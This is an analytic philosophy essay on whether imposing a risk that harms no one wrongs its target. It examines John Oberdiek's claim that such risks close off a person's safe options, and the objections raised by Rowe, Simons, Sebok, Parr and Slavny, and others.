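# Does Imposing a Risk Wrong People by Closing Off Their Safe Options? John Oberdiek's Autonomy Account

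## Why a risk that hurts no one might need justifying

The ethics of risk is the study of when people may expose one another to a chance of harm, and why such exposure should matter morally at all. Thomas Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021) gives a version of the stock example, a drunk driver. Beth drinks too much, drives home with slow reflexes and the occasional swerve, and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian on the sidewalk who never notices her. Suppose that she then gets home without hitting anyone. Adam has no injury and no bad memory, and his day goes exactly as it would have otherwise. Most people think that Beth did something wrong, and many would add that she wronged Adam in particular, but it is surprisingly hard to say what she did to him.

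John Oberdiek, a legal scholar and philosopher, thinks she reduced Adam's autonomy, without his ever knowing, because the way she drove made some of his options unsafe. Autonomy here means roughly the power to shape one's own life by choosing among worthwhile options.

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, starts from negligence, the area of law that deals with carelessness. Scholars of negligence mostly argue about what makes conduct careless. Oberdiek thinks they have skipped the question of why subjecting others to a risk calls for justification in the first place. If imposing a risk could never be impermissible, there would be no such thing as negligence. A theory of carelessness therefore assumes some answer to this question, even if its author has not worked one out.

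The question arises in much of ordinary life. In the introduction to his later book, *Imposing Risk*, Oberdiek (2017) lists cars and high-speed transit, mass-produced goods, chemicals and large construction projects among the sources of risk that earlier, more scattered societies did not have. People create these risks and can mostly control them, which is why he thinks they call for moral assessment in a way that a storm does not. But this control shows only that someone is answerable for a risk, and it leaves open what there is to answer for when, as usually happens, the risk harms no one.

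### Risk, harm and interests

In this debate, a risk of harm is a probability that harm will occur. Judith Jarvis Thomson, the American moral philosopher, wrote about "pure risk imposition", where a person imposes a risk of some unwanted outcome but may never bring that outcome about. Oberdiek describes his own cases in much the same way, provided that the unwanted outcome includes fear and disruption as well as the injury itself. A pure risk, then, is one that never turns into the threatened harm and causes its target no fear or disruption. If Adam had seen the car coming, jumped into a hedge and spent the following month afraid of that road, the risk would not have been pure, and his complaint would have been easy to explain. Pure risks matter to philosophers because any complaint about them has to be explained without pointing to injury, fear or disruption. Oberdiek counts inadvertent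 risks along with intentional ones, so it makes no difference that Beth never meant to endanger anybody.

Oberdiek counts fear and disruption as material harm, which is harm that affects a person's body, property, experience or circumstances. The word "material" is slightly misleading, since emotional distress counts too. Nonmaterial harm sets back a person's interests, in this case their interest in autonomy, without changing their material position.

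A person can be harmed without suffering damage, on the definition that Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, set out in *Harm to Others* (1984), where a harm is a setback to a person's legitimate interests. Feinberg distinguished ulterior interests, such as a career or political power, from welfare interests, such as health and freedom from coercion, which people need before they can pursue much else. The person need not notice the setback. Someone whose closest friend betrays them for thirty years without being caught has plausibly suffered a harm, even though their life never felt any different. Thomas Nagel made the general point in his essay *Death*, arguing that what happens to a person can include things that take place outside the boundaries of their body and mind. Anyone who thinks that a harm must be felt, or must affect the person's body or finances, will disagree with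 Oberdiek about harm itself, before the question of risk arises.

As Rowe points out, the main defenders of the idea that a risk can itself be a harm all adopt Feinberg's definition of harm. They disagree about which interest the risk sets back. Rowe adds that if pure risks are harms, people have an additional reason to avoid imposing them. Many more acts would also seem to demand compensation, because tort law, the law of compensation for private wrongs, generally gives a claimant nothing without a loss or harm. This last step is open to dispute, since David McCarthy has argued that people can owe compensation for imposing a risk even where the risk did no harm.

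### What "it might have hurt someone" settles

Most people would say Beth's drive was wrong because she might have killed somebody. Oberdiek does not deny that she might have, but he objects that this is a fact about Beth and does not explain what was wrong with her act.

An act is impermissible if it should not be done, while a person is blameworthy for acting on bad reasons or without care, and one can be true without the other. Suppose two drivers carry the same load of gasoline through the same town, at the same speed, in equally sound trucks. The first has checked her brakes and chosen the road because it avoids the school. The second would happily have driven past the school to save five minutes, and is on the safer road only because the other one is closed. He has a worse attitude to the people around him, and they could fairly resent it. But his trip is no more dangerous than hers,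 and if hers is permissible it is hard to see why his isn't. A person can also be blameless for an impermissible act. A driver whose drink a stranger has spiked should not be driving a gasoline truck, but nobody would blame her for it.

Oberdiek credits the clearest statement of this distinction to T. M. Scanlon, who separates assessing a person's reasoning from assessing what the person does. In Scanlon's terms, an operative reason is the reason for which someone in fact acts, and a normative reason is a reason that there really is for acting. "It might have hurt someone" is a good criticism of Beth's operative reasons. She knew, or should have known, that she could kill a pedestrian, and she let the convenience of driving home outweigh that risk. Oberdiek asks what normative reason there was, for Adam's sake, against the drive itself, given that Adam was unharmed. He thinks that citing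 the death that didn't occur just repeats the criticism of Beth. In *The Morality of Risking*, a review of Oberdiek's book for the online law journal Jotwell, Kenneth Simons (2018) reports this as one of Oberdiek's main worries about what Simons calls the obvious answer.

The obvious answer is easier to defend than this suggests. Its defender can say that a chance of killing someone is a reason against an act when we are deciding whether to do it, and that the reason's strength comes from how bad the death would be. The risk then need not be bad in itself, just as a lottery ticket can be worth buying without being enjoyable in itself. Oberdiek's project seems urgent because of the assumption that an act can wrong Adam only if the reason against it rests on something the act does to Adam. Readers who don't share that assumption will find the rest of his argument less pressing, though it could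 still be true.

### Two views that seem to conflict

James Griffin, a moral philosopher best known for his work on well-being, held that nothing matters morally unless it makes a difference to somebody's life. Oberdiek takes the claim from Griffin's *Value Judgement* (1996). It is a sensible check on moral theory because it rules out duties that benefit no one and wrongs that nobody suffers. But it also awkwardly implies that if Beth's drive made no difference to Adam's life, the drive didn't matter as far as he is concerned. We could still think badly of Beth, but Adam would have no complaint of his own.

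Rahul Kumar disagrees. In *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003) he argues that a person can be wronged without being left worse off. Kumar is a contractualist, which means he ties right and wrong to what people can justify to one another. He thinks one person wrongs another by failing to treat them as someone owed a justification. Beth acted as though nobody on the sidewalk had any claim on how she drove, so on Kumar's view she wronged Adam whatever happened next.

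Oberdiek wants to keep both. They conflict only if we assume that any difference to Adam's life must be a material one. Without that assumption, a risk could affect Adam's life in a way that meets Griffin's demand even if, as Kumar says, his body, mood and circumstances were just as they would have been without the risk.

Oberdiek's compromise favors Griffin over Kumar. Kumar's claim, in its strongest form, is that wronging someone doesn't require any harm, but Oberdiek grants only that it doesn't require material harm. Someone already persuaded by Kumar may wonder why Adam's complaint must rest on a hidden loss. Probably many people find Griffin's principle plausible and also believe that Adam was wronged, and they need the loss to hold both views.

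### Finkelstein's answer: we would rather not run the risk

Claire Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, had already argued that exposure to a risk is itself a harm because people rationally prefer to avoid it. Her article appeared in a University of Pennsylvania Law Review symposium on preferences and rational choice. She argued that, other things being equal, people prefer to have a chance of a benefit and prefer not to have a chance of a harm. Satisfying a person's preferences makes them better off and thwarting them makes them worse off, so imposing an unwanted risk on someone makes them worse off even if the danger passes. On her view, people have "a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks" (quoted in Rowe), and damage to that interest lowers their welfare.

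This would explain Adam's case neatly. He would have preferred not to have a drunk driver bearing down on him, and his not knowing about her doesn't change that. The harm would occur when she put him at risk, so his lucky escape would not cancel it. The view also fits much of how people behave, since they pay for insurance and safer cars.

Oberdiek does not accept it. Part of the difficulty is the theory of well-being it relies on, which holds that a person's life goes better or worse according to whether they get what they want. In his notes he cites Griffin's earlier book *Well-Being* and Richard Kraut's article *Desire and the Human Good*, both of which examine how far desire can explain well-being. People have many desires whose frustration does them no harm. I can want a stranger's operation to succeed, but if it fails without my hearing of it, my life is hardly worse.

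A house wired with explosives brings out a different difficulty. Offered the choice between that house and an identical one without the wiring, any sane buyer takes the second. But the buyer's preference rests on ignorance. She doesn't know whether the explosives will go off, and she does not want to be there if they do. Tell her, on perfect authority, that they never will, and the reason for the preference goes. What she wanted to avoid all along was the explosion, and the preference against the risk was only a way of acting on that wish without knowing the future. If her welfare depends on what she would want when fully informed, a risk that comes to nothing has not damaged it. Oberdiek allows for an exception: where a process is truly random, there is no settled fact for anyone to know in advance, and even full knowledge would leave the outcome open. (The same line of thought could be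 turned on his own account, since Stephen Perry has argued that risk in general vanishes as knowledge grows.)

A defender of Finkelstein can reply that many people would refuse the wired house even with the guarantee. That may be so, but one reason might be that the explosives would go off if anyone drilled into a certain wall. The guarantee would still be true if nobody ever drilled there, but the owner couldn't safely hang a shelf on that wall. This objection concerns what she can do in the house, not her attitude to risk as such, so it is much closer to Oberdiek's view than to Finkelstein's.

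The preference account still has defenders. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, argues that exposure to unwanted risks can harm people, but concedes that this view is widely unpopular and that most writers deny that exposure to risk is a harm at all. Those writers disagree with Oberdiek as well as with Finkelstein.

### Oberdiek's own argument

Oberdiek developed his alternative over three publications. In the 2009 article, *Towards a Right Against Risking*, he compared imposing a risk with laying a trap and tried to identify which risks reduce a person's autonomy. In the 2012 article, he turned to the more basic question of why risking matters morally, and argued that it affects a nonmaterial interest in autonomy. The 2017 book, as Simons describes it, added an account of risk as the probability of harm that a reasonable person would estimate from the available evidence, a developed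 right against risking, and a contractualist test for which risks people may impose.

In Oberdiek's argument, an option is something a person could choose to do or be, whether or not they ever choose it. A safe option is one they can take without suffering material harm as a result. Closing an option means making it unacceptable to choose, even if it is still physically possible.

1. Imposing a risk on someone closes some of their safe options, much as a trap hidden on a path makes the path unacceptable to walk along, including for a person who never goes that way.
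2. Having fewer safe options means having less autonomy, since on the account Oberdiek borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz autonomy requires a variety of options to choose from.
3. Having less autonomy is a setback to a legitimate interest, and so, by Feinberg's definition, a harm. It leaves the person's material position alone, which makes it a nonmaterial harm.
4. Harming people calls for justification. So imposing a risk on them calls for justification, even when the risk is pure.

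On this account, imposing a risk needs a justification, but it isn't always wrong. An ambulance driver who speeds through a town closes off some options for the people in it, but may have an excellent justification. Beth has none, and for Oberdiek that is why her drive is impermissible. Adam lost options whether or not anyone was hurt, and Beth had to justify that loss.

It is less clear which risks the conclusion covers. In the abstract of the 2012 article, Oberdiek writes that the autonomy interest is "implicated whenever one imposes risk of harm on another". In a note to the same article, he concedes that not every risk meaningfully reduces a person's options. For example, a trap in a remote forest does not meaningfully reduce the options of someone who lives and works in a city. The two statements are compatible if an act can implicate an interest without setting it back, but the third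 step of the argument requires an actual setback, so it would not hold for every risk. Oberdiek could reply that the distant trap poses no real risk to the city dweller. Otherwise, his argument covers only those pure risks that reduce a person's options enough to count, and it does not answer his original question of why the other pure risks should need justifying.

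## How a risk is said to close an option

The first step of Oberdiek's argument rests on comparing a risk to a hidden trap on a path. He accepts that a trap that catches nobody and is never discovered does not change anyone's experience. He still thinks it affects the people who might have used the path, because it "takes away the option" of stepping on that spot.

In the same sentence he puts the point more carefully, writing that the trap "renders unacceptable the exercise of the option". Anyone can still step there, but they will now get caught. More generally, Oberdiek says that imposing a risk "effectively attaches sanctions to or normatively forecloses certain options". An option is normatively foreclosed when a reason rules it out in advance. The trap creates a decisive reason not to walk on that spot, whether or not the walker knows of that reason.

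The other half of the phrase, about sanctions, is a weaker claim. A parking fine is a sanction on parking on a yellow line, and it makes that option worse but leaves it open, since a driver in a hurry may sensibly park there and pay. Oberdiek joins the two descriptions with "or", as if a risk might do either, and much of the trouble with the first step comes from the difference between them.

It is fairly easy to accept that a person can lose an option without noticing. In his Jotwell review, Simons recalls a case from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. A man wakes up in a room, enjoys talking to the person he finds there and never tries the door, which is locked. He stays willingly, but Locke concluded that he was not at liberty to leave. In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, the philosopher Joseph Bowen (2022) uses a simpler version of the case to test Oberdiek's argument. Chooser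 faces two doors, each standing for something valuable she could do. Locker secretly locks door B, and Chooser happens to pick door A. She gets what she wanted, though she had one fewer option than she thought.

Oberdiek uses everyday examples to argue that danger can close off an option, as a physical barrier can. A driver who shares a road with other cars cannot drift across the lanes as she could on an empty one. A person taking certain antibiotics, which make the skin burn easily, has to give up lying in the sun, even though nothing physically prevents it. Someone working with electricity has to avoid movements that would be harmless elsewhere. In such cases people say they "can't" do something, meaning that it would be too dangerous.

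The everyday examples help Oberdiek less than they first seem to, because the people in them know about the danger and adjust their behavior to it, while the targets of a pure risk do not. The trap and the locked doors fill that gap, since they work on people who are unaware of them. But in both the everyday examples and the trap, the forbidden move would very probably end badly. An electrician who touches a live conductor, for example, can expect a shock. Oberdiek's argument needs this feature and doesn't always have it.

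### From "would" to "might"

It is easy to confuse the chance that a person will come to harm with the chance that they would come to harm if they took a particular option. If only that option is dangerous, the first chance is the second multiplied by the chance that they take the option.

Suppose a tourist has one afternoon in a seaside town. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will take the cliff path, which isn't on his map and where someone has hidden a trap that injures everyone who walks there. He is certain to take the harbor path, where a loose rock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling on him. Each danger gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury that afternoon, so by the usual measure the risks are equal. But the trap closes the cliff path, because he cannot walk there without injury. He can still walk along the harbor, and if a thousand tourists in his position did so, about 999 would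 be unhurt.

Beth's drive combined both kinds of danger. If Adam had stepped off the curb as she passed, she would almost certainly have hit him, so for a few seconds she closed that option much as a trap would have. Simons gives a similar case on Oberdiek's behalf, in which one driver weaves through traffic and a small turn of the wheel by the driver beside him would be catastrophic. But Adam stayed on the sidewalk, where the danger was that Beth might swerve onto it. It is much less clear that a small chance of this closed the option he was actually using, which was to walk along the sidewalk.

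Oberdiek's argument has to cover the sidewalk as well as the curb. He knows that a risk is usually understood as a probability, but he thinks the possibility of harm, which the probability entails, is what matters here. Imposing a risk, he writes, "also connotes the possibility of harm". On his view the trap and the risk both make harm possible, and this is enough to make an option unacceptable.

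The best support for the claim that a risk can close an option is a case where the harm is uncertain and the option still seems closed. Suppose an army buries one mine in a field with 500 places to put a foot, and crossing the field takes 50 steps. The chance of stepping on the mine is 1 in 10. Nine crossings in ten would end safely, but a villager could still accurately say that the army had taken away the field. Similarly, it would make little difference to a trapped path if the trap jammed one time in ten. A critic who insisted that harm be certain would have to say that the mined field was still available to the village, so Oberdiek is right that an option can be closed without certain harm.

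But the possibility of harm does not in general make an option unacceptable. Harm is possible at any probability above zero, whether 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion, and people accept possible harms whenever they climb a ladder or eat a peanut. Crossing the mined field is unacceptable because the chance of death is high and there is usually little to gain. An argument that relies only on the possibility of death leaves out how likely death is.

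This is easy to miss because "safe" has two senses. The tourist can take the harbor path and will almost certainly suffer no material harm. Oberdiek can say that the rock has deprived the tourist of a safe option only if "safe" means that harm is impossible, and in that sense the path wasn't safe even without the rock.

### Four routes to the station

An example shows why it matters what closing an option means. A walker can get from her village to the station by the ridge, the river, the woods or the road. The routes are about equally pleasant, and each carries a 1 in 10 million chance of death. Then a quarry company starts work above the ridge and loosens rocks, which raises the risk of death on that route to 1 in 10,000. Later, through worse carelessness, the company raises it to 1 in 10. The walker knows nothing about the quarry, and no rock ever hits her.

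On the possibility reading, a risk closes an option if taking that option could lead to the harm, however unlikely the harm is. On the threshold reading, a risk closes an option only when the probability or severity of the harm passes some level. On the graded reading, a risk never closes an option outright but makes it worse in proportion to the risk.

| Reading | Before the quarry (1 in 10 million) | Ridge at 1 in 10,000 | Ridge at 1 in 10 |
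|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility, counting every danger | 0 routes open | 0 routes open | 0 routes open |
| Possibility, counting only the quarry's danger | 4 routes open | 3 routes open | 3 routes open |
| Threshold at 1 in 1,000 | 4 routes open | 4 routes open | 3 routes open |
| Threshold at 1 in 100,000 | 4 routes open | 3 routes open | 3 routes open |
| Graded | 4 routes open | 4 open, ridge worse by about 0.0001 of a route | 4 open, ridge worse by about 0.1 of a route |

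The possibility reading is closest to what Oberdiek writes about the possibility of harm, and it gives the strangest results. All four routes carried some chance of death before the quarry opened, so all four were already closed and the company took nothing from the walker. It would be odd for an account of why risks need justifying to clear the quarry for that reason. Oberdiek could answer that only dangers created by other people should count, since he is interested in what people do to one another. The quarry would then close the ridge, but the road would also count as closed, because its danger comes from other people's cars. Even if only the quarry's danger counts, the walker loses the same one route whether the risk is 1 in a billion, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10.

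The threshold reading fits Oberdiek's word "unacceptable" better. People do treat some dangers as ruling an option out and others as part of the background, and a line at 1 in 1,000 classifies the ridge correctly, or at least defensibly, at both stages. But whether someone closes an option then depends entirely on whether they push the risk past the line. Suppose the quarry company raises the risk on the ridge to 9 in 10,000, and a second company adds another 2 in 10,000. With the line at 1 in 1,000, the second company closes the ridge and the first closes nothing, although the first added more than four times as much danger. And once the route is closed, raising the risk from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10 takes no further option from the walker.

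The line is also hard to draw without considering what the option is for. If three equally pleasant routes were available, a walker who knew about the rocks would avoid the ridge at a risk of 1 in 10,000, because she would gain nothing from the extra danger. If the ridge were the only way to reach an injured child, she might accept 1 in 10. Acceptability therefore depends on the alternatives as well as on the risk. This fits a reading on which reasons close the option, but it is awkward for Oberdiek, because a small risk is then most likely to close an option when there are good substitutes for it, which is when losing it matters least.

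The graded reading avoids these jumps. One simple way to measure the loss is to score a perfectly safe route as 1 and subtract the chance of death. The first stage of quarrying then lowers the route's score by 0.0000999, which is 1 in 10,000 minus the danger that was already there. After the second stage, the score is 0.0999999 lower than it was at the start, a drop about a thousand times as large. Most people would weight death far more heavily than the loss of a pleasant walk, but a heavier weight multiplies both figures equally, so their ratio stays the same. This matches the ordinary belief that the company did something much worse when it raised the risk to 1 in 10.

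On the graded reading, though, no option has closed, so the comparison with the trap no longer explains much. The quarry has only made an option worse, as the parking fine did. The ridge is worse because the walker might die there, which is the obvious explanation that Oberdiek was trying to improve on. He could reply that the graded reading still adds something when the walker is never going to take the ridge. The rocks then give her no chance of dying, so the obvious explanation provides no grounds for objecting on her behalf, but her range of options has still got slightly worse. I think this reply works, but it makes the claim much more modest than the comparison with the trap suggested.

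Oberdiek seems to need the threshold reading. He speaks of options becoming unacceptable, and he concedes that not every risk meaningfully curtails what a person can do, which is hard to reconcile with the view that any possibility of harm closes an option. But the threshold reading leaves out many small risks, so it doesn't give him the explanation he wanted for pure risks as such.

### Fewer choices, or the same choices with worse odds

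Anthony Sebok, a legal scholar who reviewed the 2012 article for Jotwell, objects that to speak of a risk as limiting options is to speak "metaphorically twice over". One of his complaints is that some risks leave the number of choices exactly as it was. The person who imposes the risk simply makes a bad result more likely, or a good one less likely. (His other complaint is about whether the loss lasts once the danger has passed.)

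The ridge, with its 1 in 10,000 risk, is a good example of what he has in mind. The walker had four ways to the station before the quarry opened, and she still has four. If she learned about the rocks, she might go by the river instead, or she might take the ridge anyway, as people do when they drive instead of taking the train. Saying that one of her routes has become slightly more dangerous describes her situation completely, and it is hard to see what "she has fewer routes" would add.

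Oberdiek could reply by describing the options more finely. He could say that the walker used to have the option of walking the ridge safely and now has only the option of walking it, so she has lost an option. This works well for the trap, since walking the path without being caught really isn't an option while the trap is there. It is less convincing for the rocks, because walking the ridge safely is an outcome the walker hopes for when she chooses to walk the ridge. That outcome is still overwhelmingly likely when the risk is 1 in 10,000, and it would happen nine times out of ten even at the higher risk.

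The walker can no longer choose to walk the ridge with only a 1 in 10 million chance of death. But if options include their odds, the quarry has also added one, walking the ridge at 1 in 10,000, so the total stays at four. Nobody would say that the walker had gained an option. What matters is that the new option is worse than the old one, which is the graded reading again. If we describe options finely enough to answer Sebok, every change in anyone's chances removes one option and adds another, so we can learn nothing about autonomy by counting options.

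A better reply is to grant the objection for some risks and resist it for others. Sebok claims only that *some* pure risks leave the number of choices unchanged. When the risk is 1 in 10, the walker can still physically take four routes, but a sensible person would recommend only three, and Oberdiek was counting acceptable options from the start. He can therefore keep his description for grave dangers. The objection is much harder to answer for slight risks, which make up most of the risks that people impose on each other, and harder still for risks that no choice avoids, because they worsen the odds on every option at once.

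Bowen draws a related distinction between frustrating someone's autonomy and merely risking frustrating it. Locker frustrates Chooser's autonomy, because door B will not open. Suppose instead that he fits a faulty lock that sticks one time in ten. It would be natural to say that he might have shut door B, and that nobody can say whether he has until Chooser tries the handle. If a risk of harm works like the faulty lock, Oberdiek can say only that the person who imposes it *might* be closing an option, and the autonomy account would need its own account of risk.

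But a faulty lock differs from a falling rock in a way that helps Oberdiek. Chooser can safely try door B and, if it sticks, go through door A. The walker cannot safely try the ridge to find out whether it is a bad day and then take another route. A chance of death is a reason not to try the ridge, while a chance that the lock will stick is hardly a reason not to try door B. Oberdiek can fairly say, then, that danger affects an option before anyone takes it, though how much depends on the size of the chance.

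### The trapper's intentions

Simons suspects that the trap example persuades readers because they resent the trapper, who means to catch somebody. That resentment may make the claim about lost options look stronger than it is. A speeding driver, by contrast, may only want to arrive sooner or to feel the wind in her hair, and her driving can still be impermissible.

Simons tests this with two cases in which P, the person at risk, is unaware of the danger. In one, X lays a trap intending to confine P, and there is a 10% chance that P will fall into it. In the other, Y digs a ditch that surrounds P and would confine him just as badly for just as long, and there is an 80% chance that he will fall in. Y doesn't know that P is there, but would have found out if he had taken reasonable care. Simons argues that on Oberdiek's account X restricts P's autonomy much less than Y does, even though X set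 the trap on purpose. He concludes that the trap is a "somewhat misleading illustration" of the theory.

That seems right as a comment on the illustration, but it does little damage to the theory, and Simons himself notes that Oberdiek's real concern is the effect on other people's options. Oberdiek can say that Y closed off more of P's options and that X is more blameworthy, in keeping with the separation between act and agent that he insists on elsewhere. If P learned the facts and could have one of the two removed, he would presumably choose the ditch, though he might still be angrier with X.

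However, the percentages are P's chances of falling in, which depend partly on where he is likely to walk. They don't measure how far his options are closed, because an option counts even if he never takes it, and so his habits shouldn't matter. The ditch is worse on Oberdiek's account because it lies across every way out, while the trap lies in one place. If P always walked over the spot where X had set the trap, he might be more likely to fall into the trap than into the ditch, but the ditch would still close more options.

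A danger can close an option even if nobody intends harm, so the analogy does not depend on the trapper. Suppose a farmer digs a drainage pit and, while he is at lunch, the wind covers it with leaves. Stepping there is now as unacceptable as if he had meant to catch someone. The same is true of a natural sinkhole. But a sinkhole closes the path without wronging anybody, so closing an option is not enough to make something a wrong. To explain why the farmer has something to answer for, Oberdiek needs his further point that people, unlike the ground, can control the dangers they create.

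Simons also doubts the trap image because a sprung trap takes away a person's freedom of movement, whereas drunk drivers and careless manufacturers threaten something else. But being held in the trap is the material harm, and Oberdiek's claim is about the earlier loss of an option, which need not involve movement. A person whose medicine reacts badly with sunlight can go anywhere she likes, but she has lost the option of sunbathing.

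Rowe finds a deeper difference between a trap and a risk. A trap makes the path itself defective, even if everyone believes the path is clear. Oberdiek measures risk by a reasonable person's estimate, and Rowe doubts that an estimate can make a path defective. The quarry case weakens this objection a little, since the loose rocks are as real as any trap. But a walker can pass unharmed under a loose rock that is not going to fall that day, whereas a trap would have caught her.

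## Whether a risk that comes to nothing closed anything

Oberdiek measures risk from an "evidence-relative perspective", that of a reasonable person judging by the available evidence. When a danger passes and nobody is hurt, it is fair to ask whether anything besides that person's estimate could have closed an option.

### Why a reasonable person's estimate

Oberdiek arrives at this standard by rejecting two simpler ones. One measures a risk by the agent's own beliefs. A drunk driver who feels sure that he is driving well would then impose almost no risk, and nobody could fault him for ignoring the evidence. In his Jotwell review, Simons reports that Oberdiek finds such accounts "suitably practical but insufficiently normative". People can always act on their own beliefs, but these accounts provide no basis for criticizing those beliefs as careless.

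The other standard measures a risk by how often harm occurs in cases of the same kind. This corrects the drunk driver but runs into the reference class problem, because any case belongs to many kinds with different frequencies of harm. Suppose a coal-mining county has 100,000 residents, of whom 5,000 work in the mines, and accidents underground kill five miners a year. The yearly risk of dying in a mine is 1 in 20,000 for a resident and 1 in 1,000 for a miner. If 500 of the miners don't wear their safety equipment, and two of the five deaths are among them, the risk for that group is 1 in 250. All three figures are correct, and the death counts alone don't determine which one the mine owner should use.

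Oberdiek calls his solution "epistemic contractualism". People have a duty to describe the risks they create in a way they could justify to others, including those who bear the risks. They must take reasonable care to investigate before they act, but because moral rules are supposed to guide people, the duty extends only to what someone with ordinary limits could find out. Rowe notes that Oberdiek lets the estimate of a risk rest on frequencies where they are available. Oberdiek rejects Thomson's view that the facts as they turn out decide what a person ought to have done, because nobody can know those facts in advance.

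A reasonable person still has to choose among reference classes, and Oberdiek's rule is that "risks must be given their gravest characterization". Otherwise, people could understate the risks they impose by picking a favorable description. In his example of coal miners in West Virginia, proper respect for the miners means considering the risk to people who work in the mines, which is higher than the risk to everyone who lives in coal country. Simons accepts the example but asks whether we should then use the still higher risk to inattentive miners, miners with existing health conditions, or those who choose not to use safety equipment.

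Without some limit the rule is absurd, because the gravest class would contain only the five miners who are going to die, whose risk is 1. The appeal to available evidence prevents this, since nobody can pick out those five in advance. But it doesn't answer Simons, because an owner can predict that some miners will be inattentive, and may even know which ones.

The rule makes most sense as a rule about what the owner has to justify, and is much less suited to settling what a miner can safely do. The shaft is equally dangerous whether the owner thinks of the people in it as residents, miners or miners without helmets. If the estimate were what closed an option, she could close off the shaft as a safe option, or reopen it, by describing those people differently.

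### A revolver loaded with a blank

Rowe tests the evidence-relative account with a case in which the evidence is misleading. Adam is sitting on a park bench. Beth, whom he hasn't seen, aims a six-shooter at him, intending to kill him. She has loaded one cartridge, which she reasonably believes is live but is in fact a blank. She pulls the trigger, and the gun doesn't fire. On her evidence, the chance of shooting Adam was 1 in 6, but the real chance was zero.

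According to Rowe's "interference objection", a risk cannot by itself interfere with a person's interests, and so cannot set them back. Beth's estimate is in her head, so it does not affect the bench. Rowe quotes Parr and Slavny (2019), who make the same point in *What's Wrong with Risk?* when they write that many pure risks "exist only in the mind of the risk-taker".

This is slightly unfair to Oberdiek, because he uses a reasonable person's estimate of the risk. If a drunk driver thinks her driving is perfect, there may be nobody who actually holds the estimate that measures her risk. Rowe acknowledges that Oberdiek's account requires more than the agent's own beliefs. But the objection still holds, because the evidence that Beth's cartridge was live was misleading, and misleading evidence of a danger is not itself a small danger.

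Rowe considers the reply that autonomy is a nonmaterial interest, so it can be set back without anything touching Adam. Such an interest can be set back without physical contact, as when a friend's betrayal goes unnoticed for thirty years, but only if some fact makes things worse for the person. In the friend's case, that fact is the betrayal. Suppose instead that there was no betrayal, but that the friend's coat pocket held a stranger's letter that any reasonable reader would have taken as proof of one. The supposed victim would have lost nothing. In Adam's case, the blank removes the obvious candidate for a fact that made things worse for him.

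On a better version of the reply, whether an option is acceptable depends on the evidence. Someone who finds a mushroom that she cannot tell from a deadly species should not eat it, even if it is in fact harmless. So an estimate of risk can rule out an option even when there is no poison. However, the forager chooses on her own evidence. Adam has no evidence of a gun, so on his evidence staying on the bench is acceptable. On Beth's evidence he should get up immediately, and on the evidence of whoever packed the blank, he may as well stay. Oberdiek would have to explain why Adam's options depend on Beth's evidence when Adam is the one choosing.

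The other reply appeals to the hidden trap, which closes a path whatever anyone believes about it. But then closure depends on whether the trap actually works. If the spring has rusted through, people can walk safely over the spot, even if the trapper has every reason to think the trap works. He has tried to close the path and failed. Beth's blank is like the rusted spring, so the trap reply does not cover the blank gun.

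Options can also close when a reasonable person would notice no risk. Suppose a host makes tea from a sealed packet that someone poisoned at the factory. On the available evidence she imposes almost no risk on her guest, but he can't safely drink the tea.

Oberdiek could say that only real hazards close options, while the evidence determines whether a person may act in a way that might create a hazard. This is sensible, and it allows that the host closed an option without doing anything impermissible. But Beth acted impermissibly without closing an option, so a closed option cannot be what made her shot impermissible. Oberdiek could say that she *might* have closed the bench to Adam, but that is very close to saying that she might have hurt him, which is the explanation Oberdiek set out to replace. Or he could concede that Adam has no complaint about the blank and that only Beth's character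 is at issue. Some people will find that acceptable, but Rowe thinks Beth clearly wronged Adam.

Parr and Slavny have an explanation that doesn't need a closed option. Their "Separation Objection" starts from the observation that if it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it, and that this seems true whatever the thing is and whatever makes it wrong. If I promise to feed a neighbor's dog, for example, it can be wrong to go out drinking and risk breaking the promise. Presumably what makes breaking promises wrong explains this, and we don't need to ask whether my neighbor had fewer options that evening. Parr and Slavny think that both the autonomy account and the view that risks are harms miss this connection. On their own "Buck-Passing Account", when it is wrong to risk an act, that is because of whatever makes the act itself wrong. This makes the blank much less puzzling,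 since whatever makes it wrong to shoot Adam also counts against taking what Beth had every reason to think was a 1 in 6 chance of shooting him.

### Lottery balls and hospital patients

Perhaps Oberdiek should replace the reasonable person's estimate with objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone believes. Rowe says that an autonomy account based on objective chances would face the same problem, and he has a second case, used mainly against Finkelstein, in which nobody has made a mistake. Beth builds a lottery machine that fires a loaded gun at Adam the moment ball number 13 comes out. She turns it on, and twenty balls spin in the container.

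Rowe asks when the risk could start to harm Adam. There is no risk before Beth turns the machine on, and once a ball comes out, the gun either fires or doesn't, so the harm would have to start while the balls are spinning. But suppose a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes, can tell that ball 13, the one that fires the gun, will not come out. A rational guardian of Adam's interests who knew of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, because Adam was never going to be shot. If the risk itself harmed him, removing it should be worth something to her. A defender can say that real people can't make such predictions. Rowe answers that the harm would then depend on our ignorance, and the account would again rest on an estimate.

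Perry had reached a similar conclusion by way of the law. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, Perry (2003) repeats his earlier claim that subjecting someone to a risk cannot in itself be a harm, because of "the peculiar epistemic character of risk". He uses an English case, *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority*, in which a hospital took five days to diagnose a schoolboy's hip injury after a fall. According to *McGregor on Damages* (McGregor 2009), the risk of disability would have been 75 percent even with a prompt diagnosis, and the delay made disability certain. The boy claimed damages for the 25 percent chance of avoiding disability that he had lost. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against him because he had not shown that the delay had probably caused the disability. Lord Mackay, one of the judges, treated the matter as a question of past fact.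 When the boy reached the hospital, either enough blood vessels in his hip had survived the fall for it to heal or they had not.

Of 100 patients with the same injury and the same delay, 75 would have deteriorated anyway, and the other 25 would have recovered but for the delay. No patient lost a quarter of a recovery. The 25 percent figure reflects our ignorance about which group a patient belongs to, and it would disappear if we knew enough. The same reasoning applies to a risk that comes to nothing. If 100 drunk drivers passed 100 pedestrians and hit one of them, Adam was among the 99 who were not hit, and someone with enough information could have predicted that.

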